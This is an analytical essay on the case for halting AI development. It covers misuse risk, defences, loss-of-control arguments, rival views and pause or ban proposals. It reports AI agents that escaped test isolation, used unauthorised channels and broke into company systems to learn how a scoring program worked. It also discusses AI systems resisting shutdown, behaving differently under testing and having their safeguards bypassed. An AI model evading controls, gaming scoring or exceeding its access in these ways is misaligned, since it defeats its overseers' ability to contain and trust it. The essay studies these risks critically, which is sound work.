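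Experts are probably much less likely than the public to want to carry out an attack. Someone who spends ten years learning biology has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd, though the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway did include trained scientists. If AI replaces much of the training, people could gain the same capabilities without these restraints. Suppose each of 10,000 experts has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, for a total yearly risk of 1%. Adding 10,000 newly capable people who are each ten times as likely to attempt one raises the risk to about 10%.

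The formula also assumes that people succeed or fail independently of one another. Attackers may inspire imitators, which would raise the risk after a first attack. They may also all face the same obstacle. Suppose there is an even chance that a weapon works as feared, with a p of one in a million, and an even chance that it cannot work at all. With a million people, the risk over ten years is about 50%. Putting the average p (one in two million) into the formula gives more than 99%, because the formula treats a million people facing the same obstacle as a million separate chances. Uncertainty about a p that everyone shares therefore lengthens a civilisation's expected life. Sotos says that letting p vary would shorten it, which is right if p differs from person to person.

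These objections undermine any particular forecast, but they don't refute the claim that if the ability to cause a catastrophe became common, the rarity of people who want to cause one would not be enough protection.

### Defences against misuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, scan conversations with separate programs, and restrict access to their most capable models. If a million people could cause a catastrophe only with a model's help, safeguards that stopped 99% of them would cut the number able to do so (N) to 10,000 and the yearly risk from 63% to 1%.

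Safeguards are improving but remain imperfect. In its December 2025 report, AISI said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But getting around the safeguards against biological misuse took its experts 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The extra time would discourage casual attackers more than patient ones.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safeguards inside models have a basic weakness, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. This problem is less serious for biological weapons, because few people legitimately need the most dangerous help and a developer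 can check who they are.

Open-weight models are harder to protect. Their developers publish the parameters and can't recall the copies, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They conclude that society should use those months to strengthen other defences. A supporter of a halt can instead argue that if any dangerous capability becomes public within months, it is safer not to create it.

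Some of those other defences work no matter how the attacker got the idea. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. But an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen, so screening by nine companies out of ten does not give 90% protection. Screening software also has to recognise unfamiliar designs. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the software. After an update, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA.

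In computer security, defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, and can send a repair to millions of machines at little cost. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automatic tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and have mostly helped defenders, even though anyone can download the tools. They still expect a difficult transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, which often lack the staff to install repairs quickly.

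Health agencies cannot distribute protection against a disease as fast as software companies can distribute an update. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every week. After 100 days, an ambitious target for producing a new vaccine, there would be about two million cases. If early detection, masks and ventilation lengthened the doubling time to four weeks, there would be about 1,200. These measures would help against any outbreak, natural or deliberate, but governments have to build the capacity for them before an outbreak begins.

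For now, the main protection against a biological catastrophe is that the weapons are hard to make. The other defences have not faced many capable attackers, and both open-weight models and unscreened suppliers leave gaps in them. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for biology if AI greatly increases the number of people who can complete the physical work. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where defenders gain from the same tools.

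### Yudkowsky and Soares on loss of control

The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone does not assume that a terrorist uses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by pointing out that developers don't write goals into an AI system's code. Training only rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A critic can reply that current models mostly do what people ask, and that developers retrain them when they don't. But this shows how models behave in familiar situations, while Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what a much more capable system would do in new ones.

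People who make this argument expect training to produce goals that nobody intended, and compare it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people invented contraception. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten describes this as the difference between knowing what your creator wants and wanting it yourself. The best reply is that evolution is a poor model of AI development, because natural selection had no foresight and could not look inside a brain, whereas developers choose the training examples, test the results and can examine a model's internal workings. That should reduce the mismatch between the goals developers intend and those a model learns, but even a small mismatch could still be harmful.

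Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable system would seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. This follows only if the system pursues its goals on a large scale and for a long time. A system could have modest goals or a set of conflicting habits. One reader also objects that copies of a system might not work together, since two copies of a chess program compete when they play each other.

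If a superintelligence came into conflict with people, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win by means people could not foresee, just as a chess novice can predict that a grandmaster will beat him but not how. Sceptics object that the cleverest people don't run the world. One answer is that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind between people and a superintelligence. A stronger objection is that acting in the real world, unlike playing chess, can require factories and experiments. A system planning to use a disease would have to go through the same physical stages as a terrorist. These would slow it down, but a system that could earn money, hire people and wait might still succeed.

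Finally, proponents of a halt argue that people could not recover from the first failure of a system strong enough to take over. Engineers usually make things reliable by learning from failures, but they would have no chance to do so after this one. Tests don't solve this, because a system that behaves well when it cannot take over may behave differently when it can. The strongest reply is that weaker systems will probably fail in similar ways first, so developers can learn from them. How much they learn depends on the pace of development and on whether they fix the cause or only the behaviour they noticed.

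The claims about training have the best support. The later claims are much weaker, and Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty of catastrophe depends on all of them being true. A system with odd but limited aims, or one that tried to take over too early and failed, would leave people alive and alarmed. Their argument shows that loss of control is a serious possibility, but not that it is likely.

### The incidents of 2026

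In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena report in *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation* that about 1,200 agents were involved and some 700 took part in the attack.

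Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents performed over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it released. Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

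Three researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating the attack, according to Platformer. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The attack resembles the early part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since nobody had asked the agents to attack another company for that purpose. It also weakens the objection that copies would not work together, because more than half of the agents joined in.

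Nothing in these accounts suggests the agents were trying to take lasting control of anything. The incident was also a poor test of whether they could, because a takeover would require a system to stay hidden, keep its access to computers and withstand a long effort to remove it. The agents did not have to do any of that to learn about a scoring program.

OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards and set them a hacking test, which made an attack unusually likely. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames poor management of the test. That criticism is fair, but the isolation was itself a safety measure, and the agents got past it. If experienced developers make such mistakes with systems they know to be dangerous, less careful ones probably will too.

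In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency. This is weaker evidence of unwanted goals, because a badly designed test may lead a model to attack a real target. AISI's results are easier to interpret because it used simulated targets. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters switched off, attacked systems outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web. The more capable model overstepped its instructions more often, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

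80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that none of the incidents caused significant damage, but treats them as signs that loss of control could bring a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The incidents are good evidence that agents will act without authorisation to complete a task, and that developers cannot always prevent this. They are much weaker evidence on whether a future system would seek power for its own sake or could keep it. Outsiders also know only what the companies let them find out. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not legally required to publish as much as it did.

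### Why capability may not become power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they doubt that this will quickly give AI systems power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Developers first have to turn a capability into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

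"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to make them safe on a few roads before collecting data on more. A tool that American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Some scientific and social knowledge also requires experiments on people, and society will not let AI systems speed up those experiments without limit.

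This slow process gives people many chances to keep control. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will switch it off long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of a factory. Organisations can also limit what a system has access to, monitor its actions and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have commercial reasons to take these precautions, and point to Cruise, a self-driving car company that fell behind a more cautious rival after losing its licence. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem that developers can tackle with better tests, including tests that use AI.

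The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious institutions, while the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Doctors, for example, began asking ChatGPT for advice without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. In any case, a dangerous concentration of power might require adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument against catastrophe.

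The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary security would hold against a much more capable opponent. A good password keeps out most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the comparison, because they don't expect AI systems to become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Much of the disagreement depends on this prediction. If it is right, people can use AI to monitor AI, but otherwise the people in charge may not understand what they are approving.

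Narayanan and Kapoor have made two forecasts that can test their view. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* describes both forecasts as already false or likely to become so. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, but Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity would not count, since people often do it willingly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that widely predicted harms such as AI-driven election manipulation have not materialised, while the harmful effects of AI companions surprised most observers.

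Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 essay, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. They also expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gives it access to important ones, but in the July incident OpenAI's agents obtained their access during testing, without anyone granting it. However, people then discovered the intrusion and stopped it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument is strongest against the idea that society will quickly hand power to AI systems, and weaker against the risk that systems will take access nobody gave them.

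### What experts' probabilities are worth

Hinton's 10–20% and Irving's 50% for human extinction are two of many published estimates. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include outcomes short of extinction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

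That 5% depends on the wording of the question. A different group of respondents, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by an inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. An outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the two figures can't both be good estimates. Many respondents had probably never tried to work out a figure before.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but AI catastrophe has neither a past record nor a reliable model. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth. The figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's path, which better measurements soon resolved. Research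 might likewise show that some feared AI disasters cannot happen.

The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The project also cites commentators in early 2020 who considered a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about. This is a single example chosen with hindsight, and past scares that proved unfounded would support the opposite conclusion. Still, uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if its probability were zero.

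Experts' views are also less independent than one might assume from the number of experts. They read the same arguments, and people who fear AI are more likely to work on its safety and to publish a probability. Company leaders have the same mixed motives as when they rate their own models. The survey avoids some of these problems by including thousands of researchers who are not known for their views on risk. It shows that concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, but people who build AI systems don't necessarily know how governments, terrorists or public health services will respond to them.

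## What exactly would be halted?

People who want to "stop AI" may mean a six-month delay in training the largest models, a decades-long treaty, or a freeze on new data centres. These would stop different things, so an argument for or against one may not apply to another. A ban on superintelligence, for instance, would do little about a terrorist using a model already on sale.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty

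On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

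No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was building on GPT-4 in other ways. A company could therefore do most of what the letter asked and still make its products more capable.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, proposed a more lasting restriction that November in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. He wants hard legal limits on the computation that anyone may use to train or run neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI. Below the limits, developers could keep making systems that people understand and control. In a longer version, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he suggests limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a system. The second limit matters because a model can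 often do more when it runs with more computation.

The institute's much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how close to superintelligence a developer may come. That vagueness made it easier for people who agree on little else, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, to sign it.

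A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require states to monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23. It would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

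A slowdown needs a timetable more than a ban. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt described a "Plan A" in which a strong international agreement mostly ends the AI race and gives developers perhaps ten years to get through the most dangerous period of progress, with heavy spending on safety. The AI Futures Project used the same name for its own proposal in July 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes AI legislation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, targets the AI systems themselves.

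| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who is bound | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | The end of the agreed period |
| *Close the Gates* (November 2023) | Training or running neural networks above a computing limit | Everyone, through national and international rules | Open-ended | A decision to raise the limits |
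| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Open-ended | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Greenblatt's Plan A (October 2025) | Moving faster than the agreement allows | Countries in the agreement | Perhaps ten years | Enough progress on safety |
| MIRI's draft treaty (November 2025) | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Member states, led by the US and China | Open-ended | Development no longer carries catastrophic risks |
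| Data centre bill (March 2026) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Builders in the US | Temporary | Congress passes AI legislation |
| Superintelligence bill: pause (September 2026) | Developing systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | People and companies under US law | Temporary | A new department has its staff and rules in place |
| Superintelligence bill: ban (September 2026) | Superintelligence and some abilities that could lead to it | People and companies under US law | Permanent | Only a new law |

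The pause in the 2023 letter and the temporary pause in the superintelligence bill could each end within a year or two, and the data centre moratorium would end as soon as Congress passed AI legislation. Greenblatt's plan might take ten years. The other proposals have no end date, and the bill's ban on superintelligence is meant to be permanent. Only MIRI's draft and Plan A depend on rival states agreeing from the start. A national law could take effect sooner, but it would not bind laboratories abroad.

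### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). His bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

The permanent ban also covers what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

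This part of the bill could affect existing products much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5 implies that the model could give people added help with known chemical or biological weapons. Any model that can write a convincing lie is literally able to deceive humans. An agent that can edit files may be able to change the software that runs it, if its operator gives it access.

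Which models would be halted depends largely on whether a regulator judges them with their safeguards on or off. Mythos 5 may refuse to help with a weapon, but someone who got around the refusal could still extract the knowledge. The sponsors want a new federal department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which is a stricter standard than refusal and harder to meet. If vaccine research and weapons research draw on the same information, removing a model's ability to help with weapons may damage its ability to help with vaccines, yet Casar also hopes that AI will lead to medical breakthroughs.

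The temporary pause applies to "advanced" systems, which the House version generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through further training) such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

A literal ban on modifying these models could make some of them less safe. Developers often retrain a model after discovering that users can trick it into giving dangerous help. Without an exception for such repairs, a developer would have to leave the flaw in place, block it with separate software or withdraw the model.

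Under the bill, the pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. This could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but Congress had mostly assembled it from 22 existing agencies. The length of the pause would depend largely on the government of the day. A president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who favoured AI development could shorten it by filling posts quickly and approving weak rules.

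After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to change a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the act could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other offenders could be banned from working in the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its permission to operate, along with intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published on 3 September, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

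None of this is law. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control and that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If the bill does not pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona who helped introduce it, wants her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda on "day 1".

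In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has put forward a bill as well. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government supports them or at least gives Parliament time to debate them.

### Would existing systems count as superintelligent?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it.

| | Summary of 3 September | Bill as introduced |
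|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Range | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Most domains |
| Alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

The summary also covered any system that somebody could easily modify to reach the required level. A system has to meet only one of the two tests, so it could be illegal without being able to threaten humanity.

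The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" matters. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, Astra would arguably have been illegal under the summary's definition but not necessarily under the bill's. He was promoting his own product, so his opinion is weak evidence of what Astra can do, but a prosecutor might still cite it.

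Even without his opinion, there is a good case that the summary's definition covered existing systems. AI now matches or beats most people at school mathematics, programming exercises, expert virology questions and persuasion, which is a broad range of tasks on any ordinary reading.

The bill's definition is narrower, but it still leaves open which humans to use for comparison. A system might outperform the average adult in eight fields out of ten, but the best experts in only two. It would then exceed human performance in most fields by the first standard but not by the second. The choice of tasks also matters. The best models probably already outperform most people in most subjects on questions with definite answers, but OpenAI's own research tasks and METR's open-ended tasks suggest that they do not on whole projects.

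So existing systems fall outside the bill's definition if it compares them with skilled professionals doing complete jobs, and may fall inside if it compares them with ordinary people taking tests. An earlier Senate bill had a similar problem. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it proposed a federal programme to assess systems that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains. But a vague description does less harm when it leads to an evaluation instead of a prison sentence. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids.

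A stricter definition that compared AI with the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would clearly exclude today's systems. But it would also let developers come much closer to the danger before the ban applied.

The alternative test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, which more directly describes what people fear. A regulator couldn't check this by letting a system try, so it would have to infer the answer from smaller abilities, such as breaking into networks or evading shutdown. Experts already disagree about how much those abilities show about the larger danger.

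### Drawing the line by training compute

A limit on training compute avoids these arguments about human performance, because developers can calculate it before training starts. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the bill's threshold.

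| Model or proposed limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the bill's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 |
| Threshold in the superintelligence bill | 10^25 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | about 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 50 |
| Aguirre's 2025 limit | 10^27 | 100 |

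The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, are outside estimates by Epoch AI, because the developers did not publish their own. Grok 4's figure is 50 times the bill's threshold, so the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the model to fall below it. The threshold is therefore lower than systems the public has used for years, and the bill would stop developers from training another GPT-4 as well as from going beyond the current best models.

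That may be what the sponsors intend, since a pause that allowed training up to the current frontier would let every lagging company catch up. But the threshold also covers models that few people consider dangerous. A university group that fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 3.1 to summarise legal documents would violate the pause unless the bill exempted such work.

At the same time, some stronger models fall below the bill's threshold. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and is well below the threshold. R1 is far better at mathematics than the original GPT-4. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the ability at much lower cost. Biological design models can also be small enough to fall below the threshold.

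These errors grow as algorithms improve, so any fixed compute limit will become outdated. A lower limit, like MIRI's, catches more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones. For this reason, the EU's AI Act only presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer rather than banning the model. Compute is a crude measure, so it works better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which to prohibit.

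### Drawing it by ability, research or purpose

A limit based on tests of ability would track danger more closely than one based on size, because it would forbid a small model that helped people make a weapon and allow a large model that was bad at biology. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then someone may already have stolen or misused it. Test results also depend on how the testers use the model. OpenAI's o1 did much better on a mathematics exam when a program chose among many attempts at each problem than when it had only one attempt, so whether a limit set between the two scores allowed o1 would have depended on which method the testers used.

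Tests can also miss a dangerous ability, especially if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose developers finish 20 large models a year, 5% of them are dangerous, and tests catch nine in ten of the dangerous ones. Each new model then has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and passing, and the chance that at least one dangerous model passes in a year is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. Tests can also raise false alarms. Models easily pass the virology tests, but their scores exaggerate how much the models help a novice in the laboratory, and a regulator who relied on those scores could ban a useful model for little gain in safety.

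A ban on certain kinds of research, as in MIRI's draft, would cover the better algorithms that a compute limit misses. It would also interfere most with ordinary science. The enthusiasts who speed up NanoGPT's training, for example, build harmless models but may find methods that help a company build something dangerous. Safety research raises the same problem, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A ban narrow enough to spare this work would leave gaps, while a broad one would make officials decide which ideas scientists may pursue.

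The *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit work based on its goal, which is to build superintelligence. This would leave almost everyone alone, since a hospital that buys software to read scans has no such goal. But purpose is easy to disguise. A company could continue the same training runs and call the result an assistant. It might even be sincere, since a model can gain abilities that nobody aimed for, as GPT-3 did with translation. A prohibition on *trying* to build superintelligence would not prevent somebody from building it by accident, and it would punish a small firm that announced the ambition but lacked the means.

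Sanders and Casar's bill combines limits on compute and ability with a restriction on AI systems that develop new AI. It catches more projects, both dangerous and harmless, than any one criterion would, because a project has to stay within all three limits.

### Why a ban on superintelligence might have to start earlier

Many people would accept a ban on superintelligence more readily than a pause on current work, since nobody has built superintelligence and the ban seems to require no sacrifice today. But developers cannot reliably forecast a larger model's abilities, so a company that tried to stay just within the legal limit might discover only after training that its model had exceeded it.

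Testing a finished system would not be a safe way to find out whether it is superintelligent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, and they did it during a test. If the argument is right that people could not recover from a first failure, a ban that takes effect when a test detects superintelligence would come too late.

A safe ban therefore needs a margin, and rapid progress makes that margin large. If effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, keeps growing about 13.5-fold a year, governments that wanted to stop two years before superintelligence would have to stop at 1/182 of the level they expected it to require (13.5^2 ≈ 182). If the true level might be a thousand times lower than their best guess, they would have to stop another 2.7 years earlier.

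Recursive self-improvement could make even that margin too small. If AI systems can do most AI research, the final steps might take months instead of years, and the last safe point to stop would be before that research is automated. This is the best reason for including precursor abilities in the bill. Someone who believes superintelligence is 20 years away, or that AI will only slightly speed up AI research, has no reason to accept a halt today on these grounds.

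The margin could also keep scientists from ever reaching the consensus that would lift the ban proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. They are more likely to agree that superintelligence would be safe if they can study systems close to it, and a ban that keeps developers well away from the danger denies researchers much of that evidence. Researchers could still study existing models and work on theory, but that might not be enough to produce agreement.

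### What people could still use

None of these proposals would end the use of AI. The 2023 letter explicitly left most AI development alone, and people could have kept using GPT-4. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would leave every current product available, unless its supporters concluded that the ban had to start early. MIRI's draft would keep safe current applications available, such as chatbots and medical software, and allow new models below its limits. But 10^24 operations is only a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, so the best new models would probably be weaker than the old ones for some time.

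Aguirre would allow more development. His 2025 limit on training compute is about twice the estimated amount used for Grok 4, so a company could still replace today's models with somewhat larger ones. He is more worried about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence than about those with only one or two of these traits. A program that predicts protein structures can be far better at it than any person and still fit his idea of a useful tool.

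The superintelligence bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, as Tom's Guide points out, but new versions would arrive more slowly. Its effect on the most capable models is harder to predict, because the new department might decide that a model already in use has a prohibited ability. The company might then have to remove the ability or withdraw the model. Such a decision would not affect a student using a weaker chatbot for homework.

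The data centre moratorium would not forbid any model, so companies could keep training models, including ones more dangerous than today's, on the computers they already have. But if demand kept growing while computing capacity did not, they would have to ration access or charge more, which would also hurt people whose use of AI raises no concerns.

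## Would companies and governments agree to stop?

People often object that AI development can't be stopped, because somebody will build any technology that is possible and useful. On this view, a company or country that holds back only falls behind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called one version of this idea the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if the conjecture is true, it is compatible with a delay of decades.

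Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, goes further and argues that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it. Some would be worthless to their makers, and she includes AI that kills its makers among these. But people have also held back valuable ones. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think.

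She also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a world government or a treaty that every party is tempted to break. Nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If building superintelligence would kill the builders too, making that widely known might be enough to stop them.

That works only if the builders believe it, and the heads of the leading AI companies don't believe it about their own systems. Most of Grace's examples involved far less money than AI does. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and no investor was offering sums like that for a strep vaccine. Her examples refute the claim that useful technology always arrives on schedule, but it is harder to know whether people would hold back something as valuable as AI.

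### Three precedents

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Scientists complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the next year and later relaxed them after the feared accidents did not happen.

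The work had great scientific value but no products yet. Few laboratories could do it, and most of them published their results and relied on public grants, so colleagues could see what they were doing and funders could punish them. Restraint weakened as money came in. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were competing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the institutes had not yet certified.

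Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people, and no one has proved they have done it, even though Chinese scientists have cloned monkeys. A laboratory could hide the early stages, but a child would be harder to hide, and anyone who succeeded would probably want the credit. There has also been little pressure to clone people, because few want a cloned child and the technique that produced Dolly yielded only one lamb from 277 attempts.

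A related ban failed once. Grace notes that a scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of human embryos that became babies. That violation endangered a few children. Near-universal compliance might not be enough for AI, because a single secret superintelligence could endanger everyone.

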